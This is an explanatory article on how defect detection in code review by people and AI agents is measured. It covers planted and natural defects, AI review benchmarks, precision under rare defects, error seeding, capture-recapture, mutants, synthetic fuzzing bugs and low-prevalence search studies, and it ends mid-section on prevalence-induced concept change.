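# Detecting Planted and Unknown Defects in Code Review by People and AI Systems

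## What planted, known and unknown defects are, and how detection is measured

Code review is the reading of source code by someone other than its author, mainly to find defects and suggest improvements. Most teams review one change at a time. A developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code, and one or more reviewers comment on it before the team merges it. In a code audit, an auditor looks for defects in all or a large part of a program already in use, regardless of when they were introduced. People did both jobs for decades with only modest help from automatic checkers. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now all offer AI agents that check pull requests for security flaws (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*).

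Measuring how well a reviewer finds defects is awkward because the tester has to know the right answers. Testers therefore normally use code with a recorded defect, which either somebody planted for the test or developers once found and fixed. In daily work, the same reviewer has to find defects that nobody has recorded, and most of the code contains none of the kind the reviewer is looking for. A good test score is some evidence of how well the reviewer will do in daily work, but how much depends on a few differences between the two searches, which are easy to confuse with one another.

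Code review began as formal inspection, with prescribed roles and meetings. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, contrast that with modern review, where a few people give quick feedback without meeting. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, describe the usual sequence. The team decides which changes deserve attention, collects background on the affected files and the reason for the change, and has a reviewer check the logic and leave comments. The author of the change then revises it, and the cycle repeats until it is fit to merge. The unit under review can be a few lines, a file, a commit (one saved step in a project's history) or a whole pull request. The choice of unit matters because every rate in this field is calculated per unit of some kind.

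*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task for an AI reviewer. The input is the existing code plus a pull request, which consists of its commits, the combined line-by-line difference (the diff) and accompanying text such as the title and description. The output is a set of reviews, each pairing a plain-language comment with a concrete correction to the code. Comments may concern style, design or ease of maintenance as well as defects, but only defects matter here because a second person can check them.

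### Origin, record and hints

A planted defect is one that someone put into code on purpose, so the tester knows its type and location. Planted defects are also called seeded, injected, inserted or synthetic defects. A natural defect is a mistake that a developer made unintentionally. Many tests use defects that fall between the two. According to Yang and colleagues, several benchmarks for security review created most of their vulnerable pull requests (those with a defect that an attacker could use to break a system's security) by undoing a later repair or applying only part of it. The original mistake is natural, but the tester constructed the change that the reviewer sees, and that change centres on exactly the lines that the repair touched. Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, SecPRBench, instead uses the historical change that first introduced each vulnerability, along with any unrelated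 edits the developer made at the same time.

Planted defects are always known to the tester, while natural defects become known only when somebody finds them, and how they are found affects which ones end up in a collection. For their benchmark CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues took some bugs from review comments that the change's author had acted on before merging. They took others from later bug fixes and traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it. To do this, they used a tool that lists the commit that last changed each line. The bugs from later fixes are escaped defects, meaning that they passed the original review and were found after the merge. This tracing produces some errors because the last commit to change a line may only have tidied it, so the team had an AI check each link, then inspected a random sample of 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

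A set of known natural defects samples only the defects that somebody found, and benchmark builders usually narrow it further. Pereira and colleagues started from 2,294 recorded issues in open-source Python projects. They had an AI model discard those that a reader could not infer from the code change, then dropped every issue that did not trace to exactly one pull request, which left 584. These filters are reasonable if the aim is a fair test, but they skew the set towards defects that a reader can find. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the target flaws in SecPRBench were all eventually disclosed and repaired, and may differ from flaws that remain undiscovered.

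A hint is any information that narrows the reviewer's search: that a defect exists, its type, its location, or a description of it. CRBugBench gave its agents the change, its title and description, and a copy of the repository, but did not tell them that a bug was present. Benchmarks that ask an AI system to reproduce a published vulnerability often provide much more information. Even without a description of the flaw, a diff is a hint because it shows the reviewer where to start looking. SecPRBench caps its diffs at 30 files and 2,000 changed lines, in projects that run to millions of lines, while an auditor of the same project has no diff to narrow the search. CRBugBench also deleted all project history after the reviewed change and restricted internet access so that agents could not look up the eventual fix. Neither measure helps if the fix was in the model's training data.

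These properties combine in several ways, and a comparison between two tests often changes more than one of them at a time.

| Setting | Origin | Known to the tester? | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error seeding (planting errors to estimate how many natural ones remain) | Planted | Yes | The code, without the locations |
| Benchmark from project history | Natural | Yes | A change and its repository |
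| Reproducing a published vulnerability | Natural | Yes | Often a description of the flaw |
| Ordinary review of a pull request | Natural | No | A change and its repository |
| Audit of a whole program | Natural | No | The program |

If a reviewer does well on planted bugs and badly in an audit, the gap might arise because the planted bugs are artificial, because the test came with a short diff and the audit did not, or because nearly every test item contained a bug. Choosing between these explanations requires a comparison that varies one condition and holds the others fixed.

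### When a search ends, and who checks the findings

In a search for one known defect, the tester can stop timing and count a success as soon as a finding matches the record of that defect. If the reviewer finishes without a match, the tester can count a miss with equal confidence.

A program can also do most of the marking. In CRBugBench, three AI models compare each finding with the recorded bug, and the majority decides. On 40 reviews that the researchers also labelled by hand, the models agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A match must depend on more than the file name. SecPRBench pairs each vulnerable change with a repaired version, and a rule that gave credit for naming the right file would have credited about three in four reviews of the repaired code, where the target no longer exists. Its judge, also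 an AI model, must therefore state what distinguishes the target from nearby bugs, check that a finding explains that mechanism, and confirm that the fault is still present in the code under review.

A search for unknown defects has no definite end. A reviewer who has found nothing after a week cannot tell whether the code is sound or the search failed, and one who has found a defect has learned little about whether there is a second. In practice, reviewers stop when they run out of money, time or patience. The time taken to find a bug is therefore well defined only for a known defect. For unknown defects, the nearest equivalent is yield, the number of confirmed defects per unit of effort, and the effort must include all the unsuccessful searching.

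Each new finding also has to be verified from scratch. The validation of SecPRBench gives some idea of the work involved, even for defects already on record. For most cases, the researchers ran one triggering input on the program before the faulty change, with the change, and with the later repair added. The failure had to appear only in the version with the unrepaired change. Even with a public security record and a finished repair, only 217 of the 265 cases passed mechanical checks, and the other 48 needed human judgement. Somebody checking a new finding has no repaired version to compare against and no record to match. They have to establish that the code fails, that the failure matters, and that nobody has already reported it. Discovering that a finding is wrong may take just as long.

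### Recall, false alarms and precision

In the simplest case, each item either contains a defect of the kind sought or does not, and the reviewer either reports one or does not. The four possible outcomes are a hit (a report on a defective item), a miss (no report on a defective item), a false alarm (a report on a sound item) and a correct rejection (no report on a sound item). Three rates can be calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

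- Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of defective items that the reviewer reports: hits / (hits + misses).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly reports: false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections).
- Precision is the share of reports that are right: hits / (hits + false alarms).

Tests on known defects can usually measure recall but not precision, and the reverse is true of real searches such as audits. Measuring recall requires a count of the defects present. A tester with a list of known defects has that count, at least for the defects on the list. In an audit nobody has it, and error seeding began as a way to estimate it. Measuring precision requires a verdict on every report, which an audit team produces anyway when it checks its findings. A benchmark of known defects mostly lacks such verdicts, because a report that matches nothing on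 record might be a false alarm or a real defect that nobody had noticed. Pereira and colleagues therefore call their main measure the Known-Defect Detection Rate, the share of pull requests in which the agent finds the one labelled defect. They note that a pull request may contain other defects, and they count correct reports of those separately. SecPRBench also does not treat unmatched findings as errors.

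The false-alarm rate is arguably the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires code that someone can certify as free of defects. Each repaired version in SecPRBench is free of one particular vulnerability, and Yang and colleagues state that it is a control for that vulnerability only.

Real reviewers also return lists of findings, which complicates yes-or-no scoring. CRBugBench therefore reports recall at *k*, the share of tasks in which the known bug appears among the agent's first *k* findings. For Claude Opus 5, on bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, recall was 48.3% for the first finding alone, 79.6% for the first five and 86.0% for the first ten. These figures come from the same model output and differ only in how many findings a developer has to read, so a recall figure means little without that number.

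### Sensitivity and criterion

Two reviewers can differ in recall because one understands code better or because one reports defects more readily. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, separates these two causes. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that a defect is present. Defective items tend to give more evidence than sound ones, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the distributions. The criterion is the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before reporting a defect.

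In the standard model, which *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* sets out, both distributions are bell curves of equal width, and the usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. A reviewer with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has a d′ of about 2.5. Lowering the criterion raises recall and false alarms together and leaves d′ alone. Better understanding of the code raises d′, which allows more hits for the same number of false alarms.

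Where should the criterion sit? That depends on how common defects are and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* has the homely example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. Cycling into rain is a miss and driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and both have a price. For a code reviewer, let *p* be the prevalence, meaning the share of items that contain a defect, and measure the cost of each error against the correct response to the same item. Reporting is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of a needless report. By Bayes' theorem, that holds when

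P(x | defect) / P(x | no defect) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The left side is the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely the evidence is if the item is defective than if it is not. The right side is the criterion. If half of all items are defective and misses and false alarms are equally harmful, evidence that leans even slightly towards a defect is enough. If only one item in a hundred is defective, the evidence has to be 99 times more likely with a defect than without one. The best criterion therefore becomes stricter as defects become rarer. It becomes looser as misses become more harmful: if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, evidence that leans slightly towards a defect is enough even at one in a hundred. A security team and a team that builds an internal dashboard could therefore be right to set different criteria for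 the same code at the same prevalence.

### What rarity does to precision

Prevalence also governs precision directly. Write R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate. Out of N items, pN are defective and the reviewer reports pRN of them; the other (1 − p)N are sound and the reviewer reports (1 − p)FN of those. Dividing the true reports by all reports gives

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The number of items that somebody has to review for each true find is 1/(pR). Here is the reviewer from above, with R = 0.8 and F = 0.05, at three levels of prevalence:

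| Prevalence | Precision | Items reviewed per true find | False alarms per true find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 125 | 6.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1,250 | 62 |

The reviewer is the same in every row. It looks excellent on a test set where half the items contain a bug, but in a stream of changes where only one in a thousand does, it produces 62 false alarms for each correct report. A benchmark made up only of defective items has p = 1, so the formula gives a precision of 100% for any value of F, and the result provides no information about false alarms.

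When defects are rare, reducing false alarms can improve precision much more than raising recall. If one item in a thousand is defective, raising recall from 0.8 to 1 lifts precision only from 1.6% to about 2%. With recall still at 0.8, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08% for half of the reports to be true.

Axelsson (2000) made this argument early on in computer security, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common a condition is when judging what a positive result means. His opening example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

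Axelsson then applied it to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that generates 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real. If the detection rate falls to 0.7, 58% are still real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only around 2% are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise intrusions does. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, he added that when half of all alarms are false, most operators have probably already stopped trusting the device.

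The argument depends on the unit of counting but not on the exact traffic figures, which he says are assumptions. He counted in blocks of ten log records, and acknowledged that a more careful study would use different units for different detectors and kinds of attack. The choice of unit matters for code too. If a program has one defect, the prevalence is 1 when the item is the program and a tiny fraction when the item is a line. Either unit is valid, but R, F and p have to refer to the same kind of item in the formula.

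Axelsson also calculated the chance that there is no intrusion when there is no alarm. This is near 100% however poor the detector is, because intrusions are so rare. With one defect in a thousand items, the reviewer in the table is right 99.98% of the time when it reports no defect, but a reviewer who never reports anything is right 99.9% of the time. A clean review of a random item is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer works, and overall accuracy is close to useless as a score when defects are rare.

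### The assumption that recall and false alarms stay fixed

The table holds R and F constant while p changes by a factor of 500, but signal detection theory gives a reason to doubt that they would stay constant. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should become stricter as defects become rarer, which would lower both rates. If sensitivity stays the same (d′ of about 2.5), prevalence is one in a hundred, and the two errors are equally bad, the best criterion gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Precision is then 73%, compared with 14% in the table, but recall falls to 27%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best compromise is a recall of 63% and a precision of 29%. Unless sensitivity improves, rarer defects lead to a larger share of false alarms among the reported defects, a larger share of missed defects, or both. People do tend to miss a larger share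 of targets when the targets are rare. An AI reviewer might shift in the same way or might apply the same threshold to everything, and the formula does not show which.

Sensitivity may also change if the defects in the test differ in kind from those in the field. Axelsson reports an early sign of this from a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. The detectors' hit rates "fell sharply" on attacks that were new to them. False alarms did not rise to match, but he suspected this was an artefact, since the testers had varied the attacks and left the background traffic unchanged.

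## Planting errors to estimate how many remain

In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a way to estimate how many errors a program contains, a number that is needed to calculate recall but is unknown for ordinary code. The tester plants errors in the program, and a team that doesn't know where they are tests it. If the team finds 80% of the planted errors, it has presumably found about 80% of the natural ones too. Dividing the number of natural errors found by 0.8 then gives an estimate of how many the program started with.

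Gerald Weinberg's book *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, from about the same time, described planting errors mainly as a way to reduce programmers' overconfidence. He borrowed the idea from radar surveillance, which used a similar technique to keep operators alert during long hours at the screen.

Suppose a program contains N natural errors and the tester plants S more. The team finds s of the planted errors and n of the natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the two shares should be about the same:

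n / N ≈ s / S

Rearranging gives Mills's estimate:

N = nS / s

*A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983) credits Mills with the method. It gives this formula, rounded down, as the maximum likelihood estimate of N, the value that makes the observed counts most probable.

If the tester plants 50 errors and the team finds 40 of them along with 20 natural errors, the estimated total is 20 × 50 / 40 = 25 natural errors, so an estimated 5 remain. The 10 planted errors that the team missed are also still in the program, but the tester has a list of them and can remove them. The tester can repeat the calculation at any point. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, calls the fraction of planted errors found so far (s/S) the "seed-discovery effectiveness" of testing. The team can decide in advance how many remaining errors it will tolerate and stop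 testing when the estimate falls to that number.

The estimate is noisy even when the assumption holds. If the team has an 80% chance of finding each planted error, it could easily have found 37 or 43 instead of 40. With the same 20 natural errors found, those counts imply about 7 and 3 remaining. Farr cites a warning by Schick and Wolverton that the team should recover more than 20 planted errors on average for the estimate to be close to unbiased. Planting enough errors for that is feasible in a whole program but impractical in a pull request of a hundred lines.

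### When the two kinds are not equally easy to find

The counts in the example could also come from a program with many more errors remaining. Suppose the team finds 80% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. Then the 20 natural errors it found are 40% of 50, and 30 remain. The counts are the same as before (50 planted, 40 recovered, 20 natural errors found), so the estimate is still 5 remaining errors.

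More generally, the estimate comes out at roughly

true N × (recall on natural errors / recall on planted errors)

Here the ratio is one half, so the estimated total is half the true one. The estimate of the number remaining is too low by a factor of six, because the 20 errors already found are known and the whole shortfall is in the errors not yet found. If the planted errors are instead harder to find than the natural ones, the tester will overestimate how many natural errors remain, and the team may keep searching a program that has few errors left.

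The method assumes that planted and natural errors have the same distribution. Farr calls this assumption the method's biggest drawback and says it is impossible to check. He thinks the problem is worst late in development, when easy errors such as misspelled output are gone and only very subtle ones are left.

That last point would hold even if the planted errors were perfect copies of the mistakes that programmers make. For example, a program might start with 100 natural errors, of which 50 are easy (a round of testing finds 80% of them) and 50 are hard (a round finds 20%). The first round finds 50 errors and leaves 10 easy ones and 40 hard ones. The tester then plants 100 new errors, half easy and half hard. The second round finds 50 of the planted errors but only 16 of the 50 remaining natural ones, so the tester estimates that there were 32 natural errors before this round and that 16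 remain, when 34 actually do. The estimate is too low because the first round removed most of the easy natural errors, leaving a set that is harder to find than the planted ones. Escaped defects, which a reviewer has already missed once, should differ from freshly planted ones in the same way.

### Using a second reviewer instead of planted errors

Two people can avoid the need for artificial errors by searching the same program independently and comparing their lists. Rudner (1977), in *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, attributes this version to M. Hyman. It comes from the capture-recapture method for counting wild animals, in which biologists catch, tag and release some animals, then count the tagged ones in a second catch.

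The first reviewer's finds do the job of the planted errors. If the first reviewer finds a defects, the second finds b, and m appear on both lists, then the second reviewer has found a share m/a of the first one's defects. Assuming that this is also the second reviewer's share of all N defects, m/a = b/N, so

N = ab / m

In Rudner's example, the first debugger finds 20 errors, the second finds 25, and 6 are common to both. This gives an estimate of 83 errors, but the program contains 100. An overlap of 5 would have given exactly 100, and an overlap of 4 would have given 125. The estimate moves in large jumps because the overlap has to be a whole number, and when the lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero. Rudner's modified version, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, still gives a number in that case.

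Capture-recapture avoids the question of whether planted errors are realistic, but it requires the two reviewers' successes to be unrelated. Rudner identifies two ways this can fail. Some errors may be harder for everybody to find, so the second reviewer effectively samples only the easier ones and the estimate is too low. The reviewers may also use different techniques and be good at different things, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The following made-up cases show how large these effects can be. Each program has 100 defects, and each reviewer finds 50.

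| What the reviewers find | Overlap | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each finds half of everything, independently | 25 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Both find 80% of one half and 20% of the other | 34 | 74 | 8 | 34 |
| One finds 80% of the first half and 20% of the second, and the other the reverse | 16 | 156 | 72 | 16 |

The second row is the worrying one. When two reviewers' lists are much the same, the formula gives a low estimate of how many defects remain, even if the lists match only because the reviewers have the same blind spots. A defect that neither can see isn't counted in a, b or m. Planting copes better with variation in difficulty, since it requires only that planted errors be as easy to find, on average, as natural ones.

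Rudner also considers models that sort errors into difficulty categories. In the second row, applying the formula separately to the easy and hard halves would give the right total (40 × 40 / 32 = 50 for the easy half and 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 for the hard half). However, the estimate for the hard half depends on an overlap of two defects, and someone has to sort the defects correctly.

Independence is also hard to arrange. Rudner requires that the two debuggers have no contact, but the second reviewer of a pull request can usually read what the first one wrote. Reviewers who share a checklist will tend to look in the same places, and two runs of the same AI model probably will too. Farr objected that few organisations could afford two testing teams, and that they cut testing to make up time when a schedule slipped. Rudner's report studies the statistics under "the rash assumption" that the process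 basically works, and leaves testing that assumption to a later experiment.

### Mutants and real faults

Researchers can test whether artificial defects resemble natural ones, at least for natural defects that somebody eventually found. Most of this work concerns mutants, which are copies of a program in which a tool has made one small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, altering a condition or deleting a statement. Researchers mainly use mutants to grade test suites, the collections of automatic checks that developers run on their code. A suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects. This evidence applies only partly to code review, because test suites find faults by running the program and reviewers find them by reading it.

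Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared about 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. They began with 1,179 revisions that developers had marked as bug fixes. Of these, 836 compiled, and 437 came with a test that reproduced the fault. The researchers then separated each fix from unrelated changes and discarded the cases where they could not, which left 357.

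For each fault, Just and colleagues built pairs of test suites that were identical except for one test that exposes the fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the suite with the extra test should also detect at least one more mutant. This was true for 73% of the faults, which they call "coupled" to a mutant.

Part of that result is due to coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. A new test that runs code no earlier test had run will catch mutants there whatever else it does. In the 222 pairs where the extra test increased coverage, the mutation score rose 94% of the time, and the test caught 28 new mutants on average. In the 258 pairs where coverage stayed the same, the score rose only 59% of the time, and the test caught 2 new mutants on average. So once the tests already reach the faulty code, the link between a real fault and any particular mutant is quite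 weak.

The 95 faults with no coupled mutant are more informative for anyone who plants defects. Just and colleagues went through them by hand and judged that better mutation tools could imitate 32, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type or by calling a function that finds the first dot in a name instead of the last. For the other 63 they saw no obvious way to do it:

- 37 were wrong or oversimplified algorithms, which the developers had to modify or rewrite.
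- 7 came from extra code that should not have been there.
- 5 came from calling a similar but wrong function within the program.
- 4 depended on context, such as one place where a developer forgot to use a safer routine that the rest of the program used.
- 4 were numerical errors. One check multiplied two numbers and compared the result with zero, when it should have compared each number with zero separately.
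- 3 broke a rule that a library relies on.
- 3 required one specific wrong value, such as the wrong character code in a table.

A reader can recognise many of these faults only by knowing what the program is supposed to do. A set of planted one-line changes would contain few such faults, so a reviewer could do well on it without that knowledge.

In a second experiment, Just and colleagues used 35,141 automatically generated test suites to check whether suites that detect more mutants also detect more real faults. With coverage held equal, the suites that caught the real fault had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the 194 faults they could compare. Mutation score also correlated with real fault detection more strongly than coverage did in four of the five programs. However, all five programs were well tested, and developers had already found, fixed and written a test for every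 fault.

This is good evidence for using mutants to decide which of two test suites is better. Mills's method, however, requires a suite to detect mutants and real faults at the same rate. If one suite detected 90% of mutants and 45% of real faults, and another detected 60% and 30%, the correlation would be perfect, but the method would estimate half the true number of real faults in both cases.

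Earlier studies compared detection rates, with mixed results. Andrews, Briand and Labiche concluded in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005) that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. According to Just and colleagues, only one of the eight programs in that study had real faults, 38 of them in about 6,000 lines of code. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the work on that program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation score and real fault detection.

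If the result about hand-planted faults holds elsewhere, a tester who plants errors by hand would overestimate the number remaining.

### Synthetic bugs and fuzzers

Automatically planted bugs can mislead in the opposite direction. The clearest case comes from fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Four programs came from LAVA-M, a standard test set, and 16 came from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition.

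A tool called LAVA had planted most of the bugs. It runs the program on a sample input and looks for parts of the input that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that corrupts memory when those parts take a particular value. In the simplest version, the fuzzer has to produce one exact four-byte number, which random changes almost never do. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs in day-long runs. When Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in the compiled program, it found 655. That improvement has a lot to do with how LAVA triggers its bugs, so it is much weaker evidence of AFL's ability to find a programmer's mistakes.

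The same programs also contained at least 50 natural bugs already on public record, but none of the eight fuzzers found any of them.

The setup put many of the natural bugs out of reach, so this result is not a fair comparison between zero recall on natural bugs and high recall on planted ones. Most of the natural bugs needed an extra memory checker to show up reliably, and the researchers had not switched it on. For tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic, all 17 bugs with a known triggering input required different command-line options from the ones in use, so the faulty code never ran. In a separate experiment, improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in *file*, a program that identifies file types.

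The evidence on where the bugs are is more convincing. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's main path as the parts that fuzzers typically reach within an hour, and counted the execution steps from that path to each planted bug. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away. By contrast, the inputs that trigger the known bugs in SQLite ran 10,454 blocks of code, 34% of which no fuzzer reached in any experiment. In *file*, the fuzzers missed only 13 of 1,831 blocks, but the two natural bugs they examined by hand were each at least two functions off the main path.

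LAVA's method largely explains this. To ensure that each planted defect is a real bug that can be triggered, LAVA plants bugs along a path that the program has already taken in an observed run, and fuzzers can easily reach the same path. The natural bugs had survived earlier searches. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing *file* continuously for years, and Bundt and colleagues expect that this had already removed most of the easy bugs. Farr had the same worry about late-stage testing, where far less searching had been done.

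Newer ways of planting bugs made them only somewhat harder to find. The median time to find a bug was about one minute in the easier LAVA-M programs, four minutes in the easier Rode0day programs, and around three hours in the harder Rode0day programs. Bundt and colleagues still support using synthetic bugs because they are easy to produce, plentiful and useful for comparing fuzzers, but they recommend planting them further from commonly run code and giving them more complicated triggers.

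Görz, Mathis and colleagues propose judging fuzzers by mutants, and assume that tests that fail to detect mutants should also fail to detect real bugs. This is easier to defend than the reverse assumption, that tests that detect mutants should also detect real bugs. If planted bugs are easier to find, a tool that misses them has little chance of finding natural ones. The reverse did not hold for AFL with its list of constants, which found three-quarters of the planted bugs and none of the 50 natural ones.

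## Why people miss rare targets: visual search and screening experiments

A reviewer who does well in a test may find a smaller share of the defects in daily work because defects turn up less often there, even if they are no harder to spot. Psychologists have studied this mostly with pictures. In a visual search experiment, an observer looks at hundreds of displays, one at a time, and says whether each contains a target. The experimenter can change the prevalence, which is the share of displays that contain a target, while keeping the targets the same.

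In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for tools in displays somewhat like baggage X-rays, with overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff report these figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), where they dispute the explanation but not the figures. A tester who measured recall at 50% prevalence would have overestimated recall at 1% prevalence, expecting 93% when it was 70%.

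In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a version with guns and knives in bags. Observers missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 were in 1,000 bags. Training does not seem to prevent these misses. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that the screeners also missed rare targets.

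### Giving up early, or asking for more evidence

Observers might miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon. After a long run of displays without a target, they answer "no" faster and faster because it is nearly always right, and they miss the occasional target in a part of the display they haven't searched. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner favoured this explanation because their observers abandoned searches in less time than it took, on average, to find a target.

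Alternatively, observers might look at the target and reject it because they have started to require stronger evidence before reporting one. Under signal detection theory, this stricter criterion is the better choice when targets are rare.

Both explanations predict more misses and fewer false alarms. Someone who stops searching early also inspects fewer harmless objects, and so has fewer chances to mistake one for a target. Error rates alone therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, so researchers have turned to response times and eye movements.

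Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested the opposite extreme, a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. If people miss rare targets only because they rush the common answer, they should also rush it when the common answer is "yes". False alarms increased, as a looser criterion would predict, but the "yes" answers did not get faster. When prevalence varied during the task, the criterion and the time taken to answer "no" changed with it, while sensitivity and the time taken to answer "yes" did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes two separate decision criteria, one for how much evidence an observer requires from each object and one for how long the observer searches before quitting.

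Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked observers to find a T or an O among 24 letter-like shapes, with each target present in one display in ten. In the ordinary condition, the observers missed 32% of the targets. Eye tracking showed that in a little over half of those misses, they had never looked at the target. In the rest, they had looked straight at it and still answered "no". The experiment had no high-prevalence condition, so it doesn't show how much each kind of miss increases as targets become rarer.

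A code reviewer can likewise miss a defect by never opening the faulty file or by reading the faulty line and judging it fine, and more time would help only in the first case.

The largest synthesis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), supports the criterion shift. It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 30% or less and one near 50%. Observers were about 1.8 standard deviations stricter about reporting a target at low prevalence, and the shift grew with the gap in prevalence. Sensitivity did not change reliably (0.13 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices.

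The pooled estimate of the shift is probably too large. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which is a typical sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The estimate is also unreliable for defects that occur once in a thousand changes, because most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%.

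### Misses that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff thought many of these misses came mainly from the key press rather than from seeing or judging. Someone who has pressed the "no" key dozens of times in a row may press it again just as they notice the target. If so, they should know about the mistake and be able to correct it.

In one experiment, 20 young adults looked for a tool among up to 17 other objects, such as toys, birds and fruit. Only half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

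| Prevalence | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The observers with the extra key for correcting responses initially missed about as many targets as the others, but then corrected most of their misses on rare targets. Of their corrections, 94% reversed a miss. Even the observers without the key slowed down after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

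These results also show that signal detection measures reveal little about causes. For observers who could not correct their responses, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as prevalence fell, while d′, calculated from the hit and false alarm rates, stayed at about 3.7 across all three prevalences. A pure shift in criterion would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of pressing one key.

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, misses rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rarer, even after corrections. The rise was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, that is weak evidence that it was due to chance. Their conclusion that prevalence has no effect on errors in a search that people can correct is therefore stronger than the data support.

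Wolfe's group replied that motor errors may explain the misses in fairly simple searches, while shifts in criterion matter more in complex ones. Radiology is a good test of the motor-error explanation because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while Fleck and Mitroff's observers averaged under three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff had therefore not expected hasty key presses to cause misses in radiology, and they cited a 2003 laboratory study that had found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy.

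Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later ran the test in a working clinic. According to *Scientific American*, they slipped 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a breast screening service in Boston, adding only one or two a week so that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed as many as 30% of the cancers, a figure that *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites as an example of real-world miss rates. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* shows that radiologists, like untrained observers, missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare.

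A slip of the finger is an unlikely cause at that pace or in code review, where a reviewer spends minutes or hours on a change and can usually withdraw an approval until the team merges it. Early quitting and a stricter criterion remain possible causes.

### When rarity makes people less strict

Levari and colleagues (2018) found an effect in the opposite direction, called prevalence-induced concept change. They showed people one item at a time and asked whether a dot was blue, a face was threatening, or a proposed experiment was unethical. As real examples of a category became rarer, people began to include more ambiguous items in it.

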